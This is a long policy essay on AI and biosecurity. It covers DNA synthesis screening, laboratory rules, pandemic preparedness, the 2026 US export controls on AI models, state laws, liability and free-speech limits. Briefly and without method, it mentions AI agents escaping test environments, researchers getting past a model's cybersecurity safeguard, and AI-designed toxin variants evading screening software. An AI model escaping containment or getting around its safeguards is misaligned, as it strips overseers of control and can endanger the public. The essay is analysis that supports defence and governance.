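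The proposal concentrates on new data because thousands of people already have copies of the existing data. This limits what it can achieve, as Evo 2 shows, but the limit may matter less over time. Today's design tools are poor at predicting many dangerous traits, partly because few laboratories have measured those traits. If these measurements are what future models need most, and only a few laboratories can make them, restricting the data could work much better than restricting the models.

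Many scientists will object that open data saves lives. Chinese researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days without asking anyone for permission. An approval process that took even two weeks would be a disaster in an outbreak. It would probably also favour rich universities, as trusted access does, and shut out scientists in the countries where many outbreaks begin. Those countries might then stop sharing samples, since their own scientists might struggle to use the resulting data.

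Medical research offers a precedent for a compromise. Researchers routinely apply for access to databases of patients' genomes, which are closed to protect privacy, and genetics has flourished anyway. A biosecurity rule would be harder to apply than a privacy rule, which protects identifiable people, because officials would have to predict which measurements a future model could misuse. They would sometimes be wrong, and they would need to be able to release data within hours during an epidemic. I still expect such a rule to hinder research less than a broad filter on every chatbot, because very few laboratories produce this kind of data, whereas a filter affects every biologist who asks a question.

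## Controls on DNA orders, laboratories and outbreaks

Someone who gets dangerous advice, whether from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook, still needs materials and a laboratory to make a weapon. If society controls access to these well, it may be able to allow wider access to the advice. Such controls can burden few people. A check on DNA orders, for example, affects only people who buy DNA. The check also works whichever model gave the advice, so it still works when an open model catches up with a closed one.

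Most of the control effort so far has gone into made-to-order DNA. A scientist sends a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In a study of policy options for the EU, RAND calls this step a critical point of control because it turns a digital design into physical material.

In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law requiring sellers to screen DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry has to run. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, perhaps because those that already screen compete with companies that save money by not screening.

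### How a seller checks an order

Synthesis screening starts with two checks. Software compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The seller also checks that the customer exists and has a plausible use for the order. Most orders raise no concern and go ahead.

An employee follows up on each flagged order, for example by asking what the DNA is for and confirming the answer with the customer's institution. The seller then fills or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities. US guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, also recommends keeping records whenever a sequence of concern is transferred, so that investigators can trace it later.

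A DNA seller is better placed than a chatbot developer to make these checks. It knows exactly what the customer is ordering and where to send it, and an order can wait a day while someone makes a phone call. A customer who is wrongly flagged therefore usually faces a delay, rather than the worse answer a chatbot user would get.

The customer check is weaker than the sequence check. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped with the first US guidance in 2010, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group working on it wanted to know what people were ordering and why. The group did much less about intent. Intent matters most when the sequence check flags an order, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. A malicious insider at such a laboratory would probably pass both the customer check and the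 checks for trusted access to an AI model.

### Sequences designed by AI

A list of known threats is less useful if AI can design new ones. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software often missed AI-designed versions of known toxins. Before publishing, they warned the software's makers, who then patched it. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports that the designs evaded more than 75% of screening before the patch, and that the patched software detected about 97% of them.

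The researchers didn't make the toxins, so some of the designs might not have worked. Toxins also can't spread from person to person, which limits the harm from any that screening misses. The study shows that sellers can fix a serious weakness without stopping sales, but only if someone finds it before an attacker does. Design tools will keep improving, so the screening software needs regular testing.

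### Where screening is required

Many DNA sellers have screened orders voluntarily for years. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) found that some American companies, and many abroad, skip screening to save money.

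On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for the screening software and test it.

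According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, grantees who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who pay with private money. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded buyers has little reason to. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Two bipartisan bills could close the gap in coverage, but neither has become law. The Senate version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would direct the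 Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules.

Screening is still voluntary in the UK. The government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. By August 2026 it was considering a law that would require customer checks and reports of suspicious activity, according to Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026).

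The EU has no common screening requirement yet, and the European Commission describes national rules as "divergent or absent". Its proposed Biotech Act would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. The Commission published the Act in December 2025, and it was still a proposal in June 2026, when Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap* appeared.

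Uneven rules make screening less effective in the countries that do it, because customers can order from a less careful seller elsewhere. RAND points out that the seller pays for screening while society gets the benefit, so even companies that see its value may invest too little. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American customers, even without a treaty. This incentive won't affect companies that don't want those customers.

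The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that supply DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. An attacker might need only one company that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore adds the goal that outsiders shouldn't be able to tell which companies might let an order through. An attacker choosing blindly would reach a company that screens four times out of five, and the attempt could bring a visit from the police. But this secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge how well the system works.

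### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it. The new US policy requires approved machines to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This puts the sequence check inside the machine, much as some photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes.

The requirement applies to new machines, but many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or offer replacements, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on how American experts received the policy. One of them, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also warned that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but found some of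 its key wording vague.

### Laboratories and accidents

Laboratory controls apply after the materials arrive. In July 2026 the US government issued a policy on the high-risk life sciences research it funds. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, described its principles in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). He wrote that some experiments are too risky to pursue, including dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. For other experiments, researchers, institutions and funders must assess the risks and be accountable for them.

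Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers about what they may study, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy also doesn't stop privately funded laboratories from doing work that the government won't fund. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends risk-based safety requirements for every laboratory, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet.

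Most of these measures are meant to stop people who intend harm, but wider access to good advice may also lead to more accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people into biology and encourage them to attempt more ambitious experiments. Some will be hobbyists or work in small laboratories, with nobody responsible for safety. Laboratory accidents are frequent and usually do less damage than an attack would, but a single escaped pathogen could start an epidemic.

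Controls on misuse do little to prevent accidents by honest beginners, who have no hostile purpose for a monitor to discover and may easily pass an identity check. Many novices in Active Site's trial grew cells, with or without AI, and someone can learn to grow cells without learning to contain a pathogen.

AI could also prevent accidents, for instance by telling a beginner that an experiment needs better equipment or shouldn't be done at all. A broad biology filter may block some of that advice. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI advice makes laboratories safer overall.

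GovAI first proposes that developers ask for proof of safe laboratory practice before giving anyone access to the riskiest AI capabilities. This would fit easily into trusted access, which already involves checks on institutions. GovAI also wants a central register of accidents and near misses, safety checks by insurers and funders, and rules for when an automated laboratory must stop and wait for a person. The register would be especially useful because it would show whether accidents are increasing, but it would miss many of them unless people can report mistakes without losing their jobs or grants.

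### Defences that work against any outbreak

Some defences help whether an outbreak comes from an attack, an accident or nature. They are a good investment even if AI adds little to the risk of an attack, because natural epidemics will continue. They also don't require anyone to judge a scientist's intentions or withhold an answer.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) begins its case for these defences with the advantage that attackers have in biology. A pathogen copies itself, while defenders have to find it, develop treatments and distribute them. The report concludes that restrictions alone won't be enough. A country that can contain an outbreak quickly gives an attacker less reason to start one, and loses fewer lives if someone does.

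RAND's roadmap, also from August 2026, similarly treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes its nine measures, ranging from restricting the riskiest biological data to controlling materials and detecting misuse. Steph Guerra, the roadmap's lead author, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds in AI-enabled biology "have not yet been crossed", and that the measures need to reinforce one another.

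Deterrence probably works best on governments and organised groups that want a particular result. It may have no effect on someone who wants to cause as much death as possible or doesn't expect to survive. Preparedness still limits the damage such a person can do, which is a stronger reason to fund it than deterrence.

If cases double every week, health officials who detect an outbreak three weeks sooner face one-eighth as many cases. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national monitoring system that tests sewage and reads the genetic material in samples without looking for one particular pathogen. A test for known diseases could miss an engineered one. They also want a dedicated fund, because governments tend to cut monitoring budgets when nothing is happening.

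Vaccines take longer. The first well-tested COVID-19 vaccines reached the public nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and health organisations have since set a target of 100 days for the next pandemic. Even if they met that target, one case in an uncontrolled outbreak that doubled weekly would become about 16,000 after 14 weeks, before anyone had received a dose. The Harvard report recommends developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, keeping hospitals ready to start clinical trials, and stockpiling protective equipment for people to use while they wait.

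Cleaner indoor air could slow an outbreak from the first day, before anyone has identified the pathogen. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles whatever virus they carry, and certain kinds of ultraviolet light can inactivate microbes in the air. The same equipment can reduce ordinary colds and flu. There is less evidence on how many infections it prevents in ordinary buildings than on how well it cleans the air. It does nothing against diseases spread by mosquitoes, such as chikungunya, or through food.

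### States, and the time defences take

Screening by commercial sellers is least useful against governments, because a state with its own laboratories can make its own DNA and approve its own scientists. Several of the research projects that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had links to state institutions. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls.

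States have more to lose if others can prove what they did. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want the United States to get better at working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. Stronger evidence would make the threat of retaliation more credible. It would also reduce the chance of blaming a country for a natural outbreak, a mistake that could itself be disastrous.

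Time is a problem for all of these defences. Open models catch up with closed ones within months, but the US screening policy arrived 15 months after its deadline and won't take full effect for almost another year. Monitoring networks, vaccine factories and better ventilation will take longer still. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) points out that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

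The argument for wider access therefore depends on safeguards that are mostly incomplete. It is already persuasive for ordinary biology, where the advice adds little danger and the benefits are large. But a developer that stopped withholding the most dangerous material now would be relying on checks that many DNA sellers don't yet have to make, so the argument is much weaker for that material.

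## Who sets the rules and who answers for them

AI companies have made most of the decisions about who gets which biological advice. Anthropic wrote the rules for its own classifier, and OpenAI decides which laboratories to trust. No law in the United States or the EU lists the biology questions that an AI system must refuse. Governments have begun to impose other requirements, mainly written safety plans and reports of serious incidents. In June 2026 the US government went further and, for a few weeks, restricted who could use two companies' newest models.

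### June and July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was extremely good at finding flaws in software, which alarmed officials in Washington. On 2 June President Trump responded by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency would use secret tests to judge how well AI models can hack. A developer whose model passed a threshold could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Participation was voluntary, and a separate clause ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

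Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. Many news reports instead described this as a 30-day review before public release.

The order doesn't mention biology. A model that was excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The strongest models tend to be good at both, so officials with early access could also test them on biology, but the order doesn't require it.

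Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, it received a government directive placing both models under export controls. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

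According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. The company learned that officials had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past one of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same software flaws.

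Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it had some outside support. AP (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence when it shut the models down, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the government's case.

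On 26 June the administration let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of US organisations. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers instead of the public. AP reported that the administration had approved the customers, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but hadn't expected such severe limits.

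The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In return, according to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on later releases, tell them about misuse and search for security flaws of its own. A week later OpenAI got permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

The dispute was about hacking, but people who used Fable for medicine, law and schoolwork also lost access to it for 19 days. The directive was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. For people in other countries, wide access to the best American models therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

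### Whether this is licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

The administration can point to the order's wording and note that OpenAI agreed to a request. Just Security adds that a compulsory permit system would need a legal basis, which the order doesn't cite, and that courts would probably have blocked one. But export controls do have a legal basis, and the Commerce Department had just used them to force a company's best models off the market three days after launch. OpenAI received its request within the next two weeks. A company in its position could reasonably conclude that refusing was not a real option.

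"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of those weeks, since neither company could offer its newest model to the public until officials agreed. Later events are harder to judge because the White House finished its voluntary framework on 1 August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing could affect safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces give one critic's view.

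The large AI companies have apparently read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

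The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to look harmless. But it could publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can challenge it, because none of this would help an attacker. A normal licensing system has such rules. Without them, companies face what Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

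Many of the critics still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, and they disagree with the administration mostly about procedure. Anthropic supported such a power on the day it lost its models, provided that Congress creates it in law and the process is transparent and grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

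Any such procedure would depend on government testers whose findings the public can trust. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November some staff were already reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties may speed up decisions, but they make it harder for a tester to deliver a result the White House doesn't want.

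### What the law requires

Most binding duties on AI companies in the United States come from state law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

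US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, the same day two other representatives filed a rival bill, according to MINT Lab (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised version of the FRONTIER Act with two later proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

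| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Direct effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force | Risk assessment, safeguards, reports to the EU's AI Office | No approval needed, but the EU can restrict a model later |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports | None |
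| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before an advanced model is released | Everyone waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability | Government could block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

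Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework. California can fine a company for breaking its promises but not for promising too little, so a company with a strict and detailed framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. The law still has some value for biosecurity, because a company that has published a threshold for dangerous capabilities can't quietly ignore it.

The fines are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A company that broke the rules would probably lose more from bad publicity than from the fine.

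An audit can reveal more than a published document because auditors can see records that the public can't. For example, an auditor could compare a company's stated rules on biology with a sample of the requests it blocked and the accounts it closed. These audits would help most if the auditors included biologists and the company couldn't replace an auditor who criticised it.

The EU's rules are stricter about biology. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet that duty and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks they must always consider. Developers that sign the code must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

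Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they have to meet the duties in the AI Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some of its duties, but not the most capable ones, so a Chinese developer that offers one of those in Europe has to follow the rules. A fine can't remove the copies that people have already downloaded, however.

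Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would let a regulator find a weak biology filter before the public gets the model. It would also delay every other use of the model while the regulator decides. Approval would be a poor check on the model's behavior after release, since a model's refusals can change within weeks, as the repeated BioTIER test showed.

Evaluators who work inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, could follow such changes as they happen. They could also examine models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Banks have long had resident examiners, and a familiar risk is that they come to see things as the bank does. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when open models are only months behind closed ones.

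Incident reports have a similar weakness if nobody can check them. In 2026, AI agents escaped from several companies' test environments and entered real computer systems. Afterwards, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones, backed by the ability to investigate serious incidents.

The state laws may not last as written. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI and directs advisers to work with Congress on a single federal policy that would override state laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order can't override those laws itself, but Congress can. If Congress did so before passing a strong law of its own, the United States would have very few binding rules on how AI companies handle biological risk.

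### Liability

Victims can also sue after the harm is done. If courts made AI companies pay when their models helped someone cause an epidemic, each company would have a financial reason to prevent it, and no official would have to decide in advance which questions are too dangerous.

A lawsuit by victims of a biological attack against the company whose model advised the attacker would be hard to win. They would have to show that the attacker needed the advice, although much of the same information may have been in textbooks. The company would argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its product, caused the deaths. The damage from an epidemic could also far exceed what any company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter companies less than the size of the harm suggests.

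Insurance could help with the last problem, and an insurer might demand better safeguards before selling a policy. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, warn that insurance complements clear liability but can't replace it. A company that doesn't expect to lose in court has little reason to buy much insurance.

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This fits an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers by mistake, but it fits biological misuse less well, because a model that answers an attacker's question may be doing what its user intended.

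Liability also pushes companies only toward restricting access. A company might have to pay for a death that its model helped cause, but nobody can sue it if its filter blocks researchers and their vaccine arrives two years late. If lawmakers increase liability without doing anything for blocked users, companies will probably block more requests.

### When a gatekeeper gets it wrong

A scientist blocked by a filter has even less recourse than a user who loses an account, because that user can at least ask the company to reconsider. The laws in force cover dangerous models and serious incidents, not blocked vaccine projects, and none requires companies to publish how often they turn away legitimate biologists. Lawmakers could fairly easily add this requirement to the existing reports, and the figures would show which companies block far more than others for the same level of safety.

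Competition gives companies some reason to listen to their customers. Large customers have bargaining power, as Anthropic showed when it backed down on keeping their data. A few hundred virologists bring in much less money than the largest US banks, so they can't count on the same treatment.

A company's commercial interests can also affect what it withholds. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out that Anthropic's staff use its models to automate much of their own AI research, while safeguards stop outsiders from using Fable to do the same. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors. An AI company that started developing drugs would face the same conflict of interest when withholding biological knowledge, and its rivals would have trouble telling whether a restriction was a safety measure or a business decision.

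A company that blocks too little may face no penalty. The most permissive model in the BioTIER test answered nearly all of the restricted questions, and no US law required it to refuse more of them. Other companies can then argue that strict filters drive customers away without keeping the information from anyone.

An executive speaking for OpenAI seemed to accept part of this criticism, telling Politico that no lab should make such decisions alone. But letting the government decide brings other dangers. The Center for American Progress argues that, under the present arrangement, a president could secretly name one political party a trusted partner and leave out the other before an election, or delay a model while approving one from a company in which he had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

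The think tank has some grounds for concern, although these cases are hypothetical and it opposes the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical objections to some military uses of AI, and the two were still in court when the government imposed the export controls. Even if officials had purely technical reasons in June, they had no published standard they could use to prove it.

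The largest companies may not mind case-by-case treatment. Just Security argues that firms with good access to the White House can gain more from individual deals than from a general law. One law firm advised its clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. A university spin-off with a useful biology model is unlikely to have anyone in Washington to approach agencies on its behalf.

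A government could abuse its control over biological information. It could use a ban on dangerous pathogen research to keep AI systems from helping journalists investigate an accident at one of its own laboratories, or from helping scientists who question its account of where an outbreak began. A narrow written list of restricted topics, with a court or an independent panel to hear complaints, would make this harder. So would having one group maintain the list and another choose which companies to trust.

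### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that restricts information has to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, so Anthropic is free to refuse any biology question. A First Amendment objection arises when the government requires the refusal or forbids someone to publish a model.

Courts have ruled on publishing dangerous knowledge before. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

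A dispute over encryption is a closer parallel. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to share an encryption algorithm, but export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. Bernstein sued, and according to the legal publication Lawfare, a district court held that both the academic paper and the source code were speech. It found that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. A panel of appeal judges later also sided with Bernstein, but their court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and it never became a binding precedent.

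Another essay in Lawfare applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are made out of human expression and produce more of it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling aim and has chosen the narrowest way to achieve it. Preventing an epidemic is surely a compelling aim, so a case would probably depend on how much the law blocked. A law limited to the knowledge in BioTIER's narrowest band might survive, but one that required a filter as wide as Fable's at launch, which blocked almost all biology, probably wouldn't.

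The main reply is that nobody is speaking when a model answers. Salib (2024) argues that a chatbot can produce almost any statement, including ideas that neither its makers nor its users have thought of or endorsed, so its output isn't their speech. He accepts that some weaker protection applies, because people use AI to help them speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a law can restrict a model's weights because of the dangerous things they make possible, without regard to any message.

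This reply works better for an AI agent that operates laboratory software than for a chatbot that explains a method in words. Anyone who reads the explanation also has an interest in receiving it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. American law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student does. An AI company seldom knows what a user intends, so a law requiring it to withhold the same information from everyone would go considerably further.

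The objection is weak against most of the laws now in effect, because a company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without changing what its model tells anyone. It is much stronger against laws that require approval before release, especially for open-weight models, since uploading one looks a lot like publishing. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models.

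Courts have not decided whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965, when it held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and get a prompt ruling from a court. A licensing system for AI models with the same protections would also answer many of the complaints about how the government acted in June.

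Some critics would avoid the problem by regulating physical things. In early 2024 the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that software is a form of knowledge, and that a government could keep it from determined attackers only by censoring the internet. It recommended controls on DNA synthesis, laboratory equipment and automated laboratories, which interfere much less with speech. Its doubts about whether chatbots could help attackers rested partly on a RAND study of 2023 models and are much less convincing now. Its legal argument remains stronger, though it depends on DNA screening laws that Congress still hasn't passed.

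Informal government pressure on companies also raises a free-speech problem. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials who used a secret framework to make a company restrict its model's answers might break that rule. But a scientist whose question the model refused would find this very hard to prove, because the refusal would look the same as one the company had chosen itself.

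## Weighing the benefits of access against the risk of misuse

A developer that withholds biological advice slows down some useful research in order to prevent deaths that may never happen. To compare the two, it needs an estimate of how many people misuse would kill. The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

*added deaths a year = people who would try × rise in their chance of success × deaths if they succeed*

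As a made-up example, suppose that ten people a year would try to start an epidemic, that AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and that each successful attempt would kill a million people. AI would then add 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year on average.

This version assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. If AI also doubled that number, it would raise average deaths from 10,000 a year to 40,000, adding 30,000.

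### From test results to expected deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a longer version of this formula to estimate risk from test results. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five who don't work for a state or a terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. He splits the chance of success into the chances of making a virus in a laboratory, of overcoming the practical obstacles outside it, and of the virus spreading.

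He then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is enabling an extra 10% of science graduates in a trial to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. The second is helping people write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. In a worse scenario, AI or other tools also help discover new viruses. None of his estimates includes new safeguards.

| | Without this AI help | AI crosses both thresholds | New viruses as well |
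|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| 90% range for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 | 4,000 to 985,000 |

Crossing both thresholds adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti values this loss at roughly $100 billion, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because he thinks most of the newly capable people are less likely than biologists with doctorates to try to cause one.

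No published trial shows that a model has crossed the laboratory threshold. Active Site's trial, which used easier tasks and models from mid-2025, detected no effect on its main measure. The 14,000 figure is therefore a forecast for a hypothetical model.

The least certain number is how many people would try. Righetti found about two past cases in 30 years in which someone with a science degree might have chosen an epidemic weapon, which suggests one attempt a year per 100 million such people. A comparison with plots to kill US presidents gives a rate ten times higher. Forecasters' answers for the same group ranged from about 1 to 10,000 attempts per 100 million. He settled on 3, or 6 once AI had made success more likely.

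Public records don't establish how many people intend to carry out biological attacks, because they can miss plots that failed or that the police kept quiet. For the poison ricin, they show about one incident every three years in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending to attack with it was more than ten a year.

The share of people who try matters most when more of them are able to succeed. In Righetti's model, if 10% of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million graduates tried each year but their ability stayed the same, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. Publicity that made such attacks attractive would therefore be much more dangerous once capable models were widely available.

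Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have moved their answers closer to his. Even so, some of them gave ranges that didn't overlap.

### What experts forecast

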